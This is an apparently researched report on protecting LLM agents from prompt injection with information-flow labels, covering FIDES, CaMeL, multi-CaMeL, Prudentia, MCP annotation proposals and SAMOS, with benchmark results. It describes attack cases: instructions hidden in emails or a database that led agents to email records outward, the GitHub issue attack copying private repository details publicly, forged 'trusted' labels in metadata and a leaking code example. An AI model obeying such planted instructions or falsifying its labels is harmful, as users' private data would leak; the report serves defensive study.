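An example from Microsoft closely matches the mail assistant. Suppose Priya, a colleague in finance, has emailed the quarterly figures to Alex, the manager, and Marco, the colleague in marketing, has emailed Alex to ask for them. Suppose also that the company trusts only mail from finance. The planner reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco.

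| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's email with the figures | Trusted | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's request | Untrusted | Alex, Marco |
| The planner's reply | Untrusted | Alex |

The last list is the intersection {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco is not on it, so the check blocks the reply or asks Alex to approve it. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

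The check would also block a reply that contained only a meeting time. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used, so the system assumes it used all of them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines two basic policies for the check. The first permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, which stops injected instructions from triggering the action. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, which limits leaks even when an attacker has influenced the agent.

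### FIDES: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In a simple agent that labels its data, a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field's label is stricter, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES inserts the stored text and its label when it makes the call. The planner can therefore forward an email without reading it.

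When the planner needs information from a variable, it can send a question to a quarantined model, a separate language model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label combines the labels of the context and of everything the quarantined model read. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

To book Marco's meeting, the planner would first have the quarantined model check whether the email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, although it comes from an untrusted email, because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the day and guests into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. An attacker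 who wrote the email could cause a meeting on the wrong day, but could not add a step that sends out the sales figures.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings where testers can plant prompt injections. They counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but they discounted these after inspecting them. They had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right.

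The table gives the share of tasks that three agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them.

| Setting | No protection | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the simpler agent with labels and 84% for the unprotected one. Some failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

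### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

The planner in FIDES decides on each step as it goes. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the planner writes the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python that the planner writes from the user's request alone. If Alex asked the assistant to book the meeting Marco wants, the program might look like this:

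```python
mail = read_latest_email(sender="Marco")
day = ask_quarantined_model("Which day does the sender propose?", mail)
slot = find_free_slot(day, minutes=30)
create_event(slot, guests=["Alex", "Marco"])
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against policies written as small Python functions. For example, the value `day` comes from Marco's email, so it carries that email's tags. An instruction hidden in the email can change the value of `day`, but it cannot add a line to the program.

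A plan can contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses such plans to adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen. The planner writes a program with loops and branches in advance, and a quarantined model that can process images describes each screenshot as the program runs. An attacker who controls part of the screen may still be able to steer the agent into the wrong branch.

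Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks using two recent models, with and without CaMeL's policies. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which always enforces labels. Randori's planner can declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsement. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times without attacks. The last column covers the attacked runs that finished.

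| Agent | Model | Tasks completed | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly every attack, even without the policies. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. Fixing the plan failed when the task was open-ended. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop that could carry out any instructions in the file, so an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent.

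Switching on the policies stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Randori avoided most of that drop. However, this doesn't show that Randori is the better design, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and the margins of error are wide with 16 tasks.

### From one agent to the next

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a system of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent had to send a colleague named Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. It asked a database agent for the records, had its quarantined model summarise them, and passed the summary to a notification agent.

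The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the records as untrusted data, and the instruction didn't change their plans. But the coordinator inserted the summary into the sentence telling the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treats such a sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the records to that address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is the restatement problem from the earlier section on hostile instructions, and it occurred even though every agent followed its own rules.

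They also proved that the problem arises in any system where agents call other agents as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and users can ask an agent to pass the result of one tool to another. In such a system, some request will lead an agent to put untrusted data into the instructions for the next agent, whose plan then depends on that data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction but doesn't see the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags. In the mail assistant, the instruction could tell the booking agent to find a time on the day given in a variable, and Marco's words would appear only in that variable.

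The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Older models got most of the benefit. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in large public tests.

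On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent discovered midway that it needed a step missing from its plan. These tests fixed the plans but switched off all policies on where data may go, so they do not measure how enforcing reader lists between agents affects task completion.

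Multi-CaMeL also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from only one other, so it does not yet cover agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals. *SPA* (2026) addresses part of this gap for an agent that keeps data from one request to the next. It stores each item's content, label and description separately and shows the planner only the descriptions. It then checks the whole plan against the labels before running any of it. If the mail assistant stored notes this way, the note that finance had released the figures would still be labelled untrusted on Wednesday, because it came from a stranger's email.

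### What the guarantees cover

For these guarantees, Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the system's configuration, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that all labels are correct. FIDES therefore does not defend against hostile tool descriptions or accidental errors by a model.

Within these limits, FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, the data leaving the system does not depend on secrets the recipient is not allowed to read. The agent's choice of steps can still reveal something about those secrets. If the assistant called a crisis meeting whenever sales fell, anyone who saw the meeting on the calendar would learn that sales had fallen. A stronger property, noninterference, would require everything an outsider can observe to be the same whatever the secrets are. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive,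 because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

CaMeL is also designed to track such indirect flows, but its paper does not prove that it catches them all, and Garby and colleagues found that it misses some. The program below adapts their example to the sales figures.

```python
high = True
low = True
if sales > 4_000_000:
    low = False
if low:
    high = False
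if high:
    send_email("outsider", "Sales were high")
```

Suppose sales were €5 million. The program sets `low` to false and, because this depended on a secret, the interpreter labels `low` as secret. The program then skips the line that would set `high` to false, so `high` stays true. `high` also keeps its public label, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line that changes the variable runs. The program therefore sends the email, which reveals that sales exceeded €4 million.

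The software around the interpreter creates a second gap because it starts a new attempt when a plan fails. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and nothing tracks these bits across attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that multi-CaMeL inherits the problem with skipped lines but doesn't retry failed plans.

Garby and colleagues closed both gaps by designing a small programming language for agents in which every operation updates the labels. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee allows for the randomness of models. Its one exception is that a secret may affect whether a program finishes. Randori is written in this language. The proof removes doubt about the tracking, but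 the guarantee still depends on correct labels.

### When labels become too strict

Labels only become stricter as data passes through a system. After enough handoffs, almost everything is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it. A company whose agents are constantly blocked will probably turn the label checks off.

One response, which Costa and colleagues attribute to Siddiqui and colleagues, is to identify the messages that influenced a model's answer and generate the answer again from those messages alone. For a reply to Marco that only names a time, the software could leave out Priya's email and produce much the same text. The permitted readers would then be Alex and Marco, so the assistant could send the reply. *APPA* (2026) instead lets the agent handle restricted data in an isolated branch of its conversation, opened when a block makes one necessary. It does not undo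 actions the agent has already taken in the outside world from that branch.

The best results come from giving the planner the policies in advance. In FIDES and CaMeL, the planner encounters a policy only when a check fails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into an agent called Prudentia, whose planner is given the label of its context and the policy of each tool. The planner must also justify opening a variable before it does so.

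They argue that earlier tests were unfair to labels. Those tests counted a task as failed if a protected agent needed approval even once, although many commercial agents ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo, assuming the user would grant them. The table shows their results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
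|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks with no approvals as the agent without labels did with unlimited approvals. This is good evidence that over-strict labels partly result from poor planning, which better models can reduce. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also costs more to run, at 3.9 US cents per banking task with GPT-4o compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES.

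Some tasks require the assistant to read untrusted data. If a colleague emails Alex a list of ten jobs, the assistant has to read the email to know what to do. It could ask Alex to approve each job. Prudentia can instead ask Alex once to endorse the email, and then treat its contents as trusted. This saves nine interruptions, but any instruction that Alex overlooked in the email would also be treated as trusted.

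### Who sets the labels, and who may relax them

Someone has to decide what each label should be, and simple rules often get it wrong. Costa and colleagues assume an email's only readers are its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it to others. An experimental version of GitHub's MCP server, which Microsoft helped build, labels everything in a private code repository as trusted. If an employee pasted text from a public forum into that repository, any instructions in the text would also be labeled as trusted.

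Cautious defaults can help where nobody has written a rule. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Software can apply these defaults without understanding the data, but the defaults make the labels even stricter.

A system also needs a way to deliberately relax a confidentiality label, which is called declassification. The manager's rule lets Marco see the figures on Friday, but a list of readers has no date, so a person or program has to add him to it that day. If the assistant could declassify the figures whenever it read that finance had released them, the stranger's false email would be enough to make it do so.

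A common safeguard is robust declassification, which allows an agent to relax a label only when nothing untrusted has influenced its decision. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a work chat allows a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the chat may read the contents. Otherwise, the system asks the user for approval and names the people who would gain access.

This protects against attackers but does little against an agent's own mistakes. Suppose Alex asks the assistant on Wednesday to brief Marco on the quarter, and the assistant reads only Priya's trusted email. Because the context is trusted, this kind of policy would let the assistant send Marco the figures. A policy that also required permitted recipients would block the message, but then Alex could not deliberately release the figures without first changing their label.

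Kolluri and colleagues left declassification of whole items out of Prudentia because whether it is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, Prudentia asks the user about each message. The researchers acknowledge that people who get many such requests start approving them without much thought, so this works only if the requests are rare.

FIDES can also relax a label when an answer is very short, as with the yes-or-no question about Marco's meeting. The risk grows with the number of questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million values, enough to reveal a sales figure quite precisely. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor who sees such an answer pass the check cannot tell whether it was harmless or a leak. In their language, each endorsement is a visible instruction in the program, so an auditor can find every one, though someone still has to judge whether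 each was wise. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data can never expose a secret.

### False statements and missing conditions

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a text file. The attacker replaced the file with a false payment request. The planner had endorsed the file in advance because it could not do the task otherwise, and the agent paid the attacker. No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if both arrive in the same file. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to endorse data, no attack succeeded, but with MiMo-v2.5 the agent completed 26 of 48 runs instead of 31. The CaMeL paper reports the same attack and places it outside what the system defends against.

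More detailed labels can narrow the problem. Costa and colleagues note that an integrity label can list everyone who may have contributed to an item, and that when items are combined, the new label is the union of their lists. A policy could then reject a notice that the figures are public if anyone outside finance may have contributed to it. The stranger's email would fail that test. But if Priya mistakenly wrote that the release was on Wednesday, her statement would pass, because she has the authority to make it.

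Labels can partly make up for conditions lost in a summary. If software turned the manager's rule into a list of permitted readers on Monday and attached it to the figures, the list would still apply on Wednesday even if the assistant's notes no longer mentioned the rule. This works only for conditions that someone has turned into a label. If Priya had added that the figures were provisional, a list of readers couldn't express that. A summary that left it out could still have a correct label and reach the right people, but they wouldn't learn from it that the figures were provisional.

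Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a similar failure in their maintenance tests. When an agent could not find data for the machine or period in the request, it sometimes returned data for a different one. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the answer, so it continued with the wrong data.

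## How could such labels be written into a shared protocol?

FIDES and CaMeL keep their labels inside software that one developer controls. If the mail assistant uses tools from several companies, the assistant and the tools' servers must share a label format and agree on what each label means. MCP has a metadata field that can hold labels, and Microsoft and GitHub have built a prototype that uses it, but as of late November 2026 the protocol had no standard label for the data passing through it. A standard format would also be easier to define than a way for clients to decide whether to believe the labels they receive.

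### The four hints MCP already has

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach annotations that describe how each tool behaves, including four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user first |
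| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as the riskiest kind. Many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation.

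The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. Most clients trust any server the user has installed.

The hints describe tools, not data. A mail search can return both Priya's sales figures and a stranger's email, and its hints are the same for both. The danger also depends on which tools an agent has. Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. The mail assistant has all three if it can read and send mail, but no single tool's hints show this.

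### SEP-1913: annotations on results

People who want to change MCP write a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, responds to gaps that the two companies found while running MCP in production. It would add annotations to the data in requests and results. Morrow, posting as SamMorrowDrums in *SEP-1862* (2025), lists five fields for a result:

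- `sensitiveHint` gives a level of sensitivity: low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` marks data from outside.
- `maliciousActivityHint` warns of a possible attack.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

If a search returns ten emails, the server can annotate each one separately. The client can attach the same kind of annotations to later requests, so the next server receives them too.

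The proposal also has rules for combining annotations, which Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises. Sensitivity can rise within a session but never fall, a yes-or-no warning stays on once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. If the session has sensitivity *s*, warning *w* and set of sources *A*, and a new result has *s′*, *w′* and *A′*, the client updates them as follows:

- *s* becomes max(*s*, *s′*)
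- *w* becomes *w* or *w′*
- *A* becomes *A* ∪ *A′*

These rules apply the join from the previous section to a whole session. Suppose the assistant reads Priya's email and then one from a stranger.

| | Sensitivity | Private | From outside | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's email | High | Yes | No | Priya |
| Stranger's email | Low | No | Yes | The stranger |
| Session after both | High | Yes | Yes | Priya, the stranger |

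The client could then refuse to send anything to an open-world tool for the rest of the session unless Alex approves. This would stop an instruction in the stranger's email from sending out the figures.

These fields can't fully express the manager's rule. `privateHint` doesn't identify who may read the data, so a reply to Priya containing her own figures would trigger the same warning as a reply to Marco. The fields also can't record Friday's deadline, so sensitivity would stay high after it passed.

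"Session" is also harder to interpret now that the July 2026 version of MCP has removed sessions from the protocol. The client would therefore have to decide which calls belong together and keep the running totals itself.

Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, submitted a Python library that implements the proposal. The library adds categories of sensitive data, such as health records and credentials, and includes a policy engine. Sharma tried it on an example clinic server with eight annotated tools and in a demonstration of leaks between agents. The submission doesn't report how many attacks the annotations stop or how many legitimate tasks they block.

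A companion proposal, SEP-1862, would let a client request hints about a call before making it. At present, a tool that can both read and delete files has to be labelled destructive, so clients ask for confirmation even when it only reads. Under SEP-1862, the client would send the tool's name and the intended arguments, and the server would return hints for that call. Combined with SEP-1913, this could show the client in advance that a file is private. It is less suitable for outgoing data, because a client that put the sales figures in the arguments to check whether sending them was safe would already have sent them to the server.

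### Where the proposal stands

SEP-1913 was a draft in March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, adopted in April, also lists it as a draft. SEP-1913 was not in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals on 28 November. None of the official extensions in the protocol's *MCP Extensions* covers trust labels.

The charter belongs to an interest group facilitated by Morrow and Reichel. One of the group's open questions is still whether tool results should carry annotations at all. The group can make recommendations but can't sponsor a proposal. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, only a working group or, in exceptional cases, the project's Core Maintainers can do that.

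The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November applies this requirement to older proposals before their next formal review. Trust labels are not among the roadmap's listed priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027. According to the Model Context Protocol release schedule, every proposal for that version must be final and merged by mid-January. SEP-1913 will almost certainly miss that date, so the earliest realistic release for it is September 2027.

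The proposal could instead become an optional extension, which can develop between releases. To be stable, an extension needs a client and a server, built independently, that work together. Developers would still have to enable it.

Optional labels can also go unused. MCP lets servers mark the intended audience and priority of content, but most developers have not adopted these marks, and the roadmap mentions possibly deprecating them.

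### The Microsoft and GitHub prototype

Microsoft and GitHub built a prototype that puts labels in `_meta`, the metadata field of MCP tool calls and results, so it doesn't need a new version of the protocol. Clients and servers that don't recognise the labels can ignore them and work as before.

A label can apply to a whole message or to part of it. The prototype identifies parts with JSONPath, a standard notation for locations in structured data, where `$` stands for the whole. A part without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it.

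Suppose Marco has asked for the figures and the planner has read his request. The planner has not read Priya's email. As in FIDES, the software keeps that email in a variable and inserts its text into the reply. A simplified call to the mail tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "marco",
      "subject": "The quarter",
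      "body": "Sales this quarter were €4 million."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/labels": {
        "$": {
          "integrity": "untrusted",
          "confidentiality": ["alex", "marco"]
        },
        "$.arguments.body": {
          "integrity": "trusted",
          "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first label marks the whole call as untrusted because Marco's email influenced it. The recipient and subject take this label too. The body has its own label, which comes from Priya's email.

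The server can publish a policy for each tool in the metadata of its tool list. The prototype uses an existing policy language, Rego. Before a tool call, a policy engine reads the labels and decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. A policy can also look up facts by calling a read-only tool on the server, for example to get the current members of a chat channel.

Under Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages, the engine would ask Alex to approve this call because the call is untrusted and Marco is not permitted to read the body.

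For servers that don't provide labels, Microsoft released an open-source gateway that passes calls between client and server and adds the labels. For each tool, someone has to specify the structure of its results, write a function that computes the results' labels from the arguments' labels, and choose or write a policy.

Microsoft also suggests an easier method based on the four hints. The client always allows a read-only tool that stays within a closed system. If a read-only tool contacts the outside world, the client allows it only when all the arguments are public, because even a web search can reveal a secret. The client asks the user before any destructive call. This method requires no work for each tool, but it depends on hints that many servers omit.

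Support in GitHub's products was experimental when Microsoft described it. Users of GitHub's MCP server had to request labels with a special header, and users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, had to set a flag. Copilot CLI kept a single label for its whole context and attached it to every call, so it didn't use the finer labels in the example above. It enforced policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server. Microsoft also included label checks in the Python version of its Agent Framework, which developers can enable with a configuration setting.

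It is unclear whether GitHub's current releases still include these features. *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the label code in version 1.0.4 of GitHub's server, dates from 11 May. It defines only the format of the labels and leaves enforcement to a separate service. According to a notice on the documentation site, the latest version of the server's code doesn't contain this package, so GitHub may have removed the labels or just moved them.

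Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a formal proposal. Until there is one, the labels will work only between programs whose developers have agreed on them. The reader lists are also a problem, because in Microsoft's example they contain user identifiers from one company's directory, which another company's server could not match to its own users.

### Labelling tools instead of data

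Labelling every item is laborious. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labelling tools instead. The system, SAMOS, gives each tool one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the confidentiality of where it writes. Each label is either high or low. Optional annotations list the capabilities the tool needs, such as network addresses, folders or programs. The tool's developer or an administrator writes the labels, and a gateway checks every call.

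Ntousakis tested SAMOS on one known attack against GitHub's MCP server, an attack Microsoft also uses as an example. A user asks an agent to handle the open issues in a public code repository. One of the issues, written by an attacker, asks for information about the repository author's other projects. The agent then reads the user's private repositories and copies details from them into a public file.

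SAMOS and Microsoft's prototype stop this attack at different steps. In SAMOS, reading the public issue marks the session as low, and the gateway then blocks the agent from reading a private repository. Microsoft's prototype lets the agent read the repository, but the context is then labeled both "untrusted" and "private", so the prototype prevents the agent from posting anything publicly.

Both approaches keep the private data from becoming public, but SAMOS also blocks harmless work. For example, a developer might want the agent to read a public bug report and fix the bug in a private repository. SAMOS would block this because it has no separate label for integrity and treats anything public as potentially dangerous. Microsoft's prototype would allow the fix if the agent didn't publish the result and no policy required trusted context for changing private code.

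Tool labels also fail when one tool handles both public and private data. GitHub's file reader, for example, can open both kinds of repository. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it into two tools or having it return a confidentiality level with each result. The second option is a data label, so even a system designed to avoid data labels may need some.

The thesis reports no tests of how many ordinary tasks SAMOS blocks. SAMOS also relies on sessions that begin when a client connects. Since MCP no longer has such sessions, the gateway would need another way to identify which calls belong to the same conversation.

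Someone has to write the tool labels by hand, which Ntousakis calls the main limitation. A program might infer them by analysing a tool's source code and deployment files and watching what the tool does when it runs. This could work well for capabilities, because a tool that opens a connection to an outside address can send data out, regardless of its description. But analysing the mail tool's code could not reveal that the sales figures are confidential until Friday, because the manager decides that.

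The three designs differ in what they label and who does the work.

| | SEP-1913 | Microsoft and GitHub | SAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled object | A request, a result or one item in a result | A call, a result or any part of one | A tool |
| Information in the label | Sensitivity, warnings, sources | Trusted or untrusted; public, private or a list of readers | High or low for reading and for writing; capabilities |
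| Who supplies it | Server and client | Server, client or gateway | Tool developer or administrator |
| What checks it | Client | Policy engine | Gateway |

Developers can use hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, to find out which labels they need. They start with a harm, work back to the steps that could cause it, and write a rule that interrupts those steps. In the mail assistant, the harm is that someone outside finance sees the figures before Friday. A rule against this has to refer to the type of information, the recipient's department and the date. None of the three designs has a standard field for a date, though a policy could check the calendar.

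### Can a dishonest server defeat the labels?

MCP's designers raised this problem when they discussed the first annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol post, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling the annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. The objection also applies to the newer labels, because servers supply many of them.

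It applies less to the attacks described so far. In the GitHub attack, an honest server passed on an issue that an attacker had written. The mail server that delivers a stranger's false claim about the sales figures is also honest. An honest server can label such text as untrusted, and the label then protects the user even though the text is hostile.

A server run by an attacker, however, can attach false labels. If it labels harmless data as untrusted and private, the agent does less work than it could, but if it labels a hostile instruction as trusted, the agent may obey it.

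A client can prevent the second kind of lie by assigning its own label to everything from a given server and combining it with the server's label:

label used = label from server ⊔ label from client

If the client treats everything from a weather service as untrusted, a result stays untrusted even if the service labels it as trusted. A server's label can therefore add restrictions but not remove them.

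If the client treated everything from the mail server as untrusted, its labels could no longer distinguish Priya's email from a stranger's. To keep that distinction, the client has to rely on the mail server to identify each sender. A gateway doesn't remove this dependence. Its labelling function may read the sender's name, but the mail server supplies that name, so a false name produces a false label.

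Companies can reduce the risk by using only servers that they run or have vetted. The designers suggest that a company base policy decisions on annotations from its own servers and treat those from an unknown server as information at most. Companies have to repeat the vetting, though, because a server's operator can change a tool after a company has approved it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a separate specification, includes a scanner that looks for such changes and for hidden instructions in tool descriptions.

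The strongest protection works even if the server is dishonest. The designers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which something else enforces. Ntousakis shows how to turn a hint into a contract. If a developer declares that a calculator tool needs no network access, the administrator can run it in a container that has none. If the declaration is false, the tool fails instead of leaking data.

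Containers work only for servers that the company runs itself. Once a remote server has received the figures, no label can control what its operator does with them, so the client has to decide whether to send them. It should not rely only on the remote server's own policy, since a dishonest operator could publish one that allows everything, or return a false list of channel members if the policy depends on one. For calls that send out private data, the client needs a policy from someone it already trusts.

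### Tampering with the metadata

An attacker might also change an honest label. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that attackers could insert entries into `_meta` to gain privileges. The Model Context Protocol schema of November 2025 already included this field, although the article, published a month before the final July specification, describes it as new. The July version made the field compulsory in every request, so more software now has to process it. If clients base security decisions on labels in that field, changing "untrusted" to "trusted" could be enough for an attack.

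An encrypted connection stops outsiders from changing labels in transit, but the programs at either end can still write false ones. The language model is the most exposed, because if it wrote the labels for its own calls, an injected instruction could make it mark them as trusted. In Microsoft's prototype, the software around the model attaches the labels, and the model cannot influence them.

A server also can't use labels from clients to protect its own data, because anyone can modify a client to label all its calls as trusted. The server still has to check what each caller may access.

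Gateways and other intermediaries can read and change messages that pass through them. Microsoft's security gateway specification includes message signing with HMAC, a method in which both sides use a shared secret key to compute a check code. Each message also contains a one-time value, so an attacker can't resend an old message. To protect a label, the check code has to be computed from the label and the content together. Otherwise an attacker could move the label from a harmless message to a hostile one.

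Labels can also disappear without any attack. If the mail assistant sends the figures to the booking agent over A2A, the labels in MCP's metadata are lost unless the assistant's software copies them into the A2A message. If the booking agent assumes that unlabelled data is public and trusted, an attacker can defeat the scheme by deleting labels. The safe default is to treat such data as private and untrusted, but then every component that drops labels limits what the agents after it can do without a person's approval.

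## Can a protocol check that two components understand a message alike?

A protocol can check that two components use the same written definitions and that a message contains every detail those definitions require. It can also make the receiver state its interpretation so the sender can correct it. Such checks reduced misunderstandings in the few tests that measured this, but a receiver can pass every check and still ignore the manager's rule.

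### Messages as acts

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. As Labrou, Finin and Peng explained in *Agent Communication Languages* (1999), its designers treated sending a message as an act, such as asking or telling, and put the name of the act at the start. In KQML, the mail assistant could ask the booking agent for a free half hour like this:

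```
(ask-one
  :sender     mail-assistant
  :receiver   booking-agent
  :content    (FREE-SLOT thursday 30 ?start)
  :reply-with slot-query
  :language   PROLOG
  :ontology   OFFICE-CALENDAR)
```

KQML has no rules for the content itself. The last field names an ontology, a vocabulary that defines the terms in the content and how they relate. The receiver must already have that vocabulary.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later developed a similar language called FIPA-ACL. Both languages defined their acts by what the agents believe and want. In FIPA-ACL, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if

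B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second means that *i* does not think *j* already has a view on φ, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect, B*ⱼ*φ, is that *j* comes to believe φ too.

The KQML act "tell" was stricter because it also required the sender to know that the receiver wanted the information. The mail assistant could not have used "tell" to warn the booking agent about the sales figures unless the booking agent had asked. Labrou and colleagues suggested a separate act for unsolicited statements.

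FIPA (2002) adopted a standard list of 22 acts. One of them, "agree", has a place for a condition, which MCP and A2A lack. The mail assistant could have agreed to send Marco the figures on condition that it was Friday. But the list has no act for forbidding something, so an agent would have had to express the manager's rule as a request or a statement.

"Not-understood" was the only act that every compliant agent had to support. It let an agent report that it couldn't interpret a message, but an agent that had confidently misread the message had no reason to send such a report.

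### Beliefs that nobody can inspect

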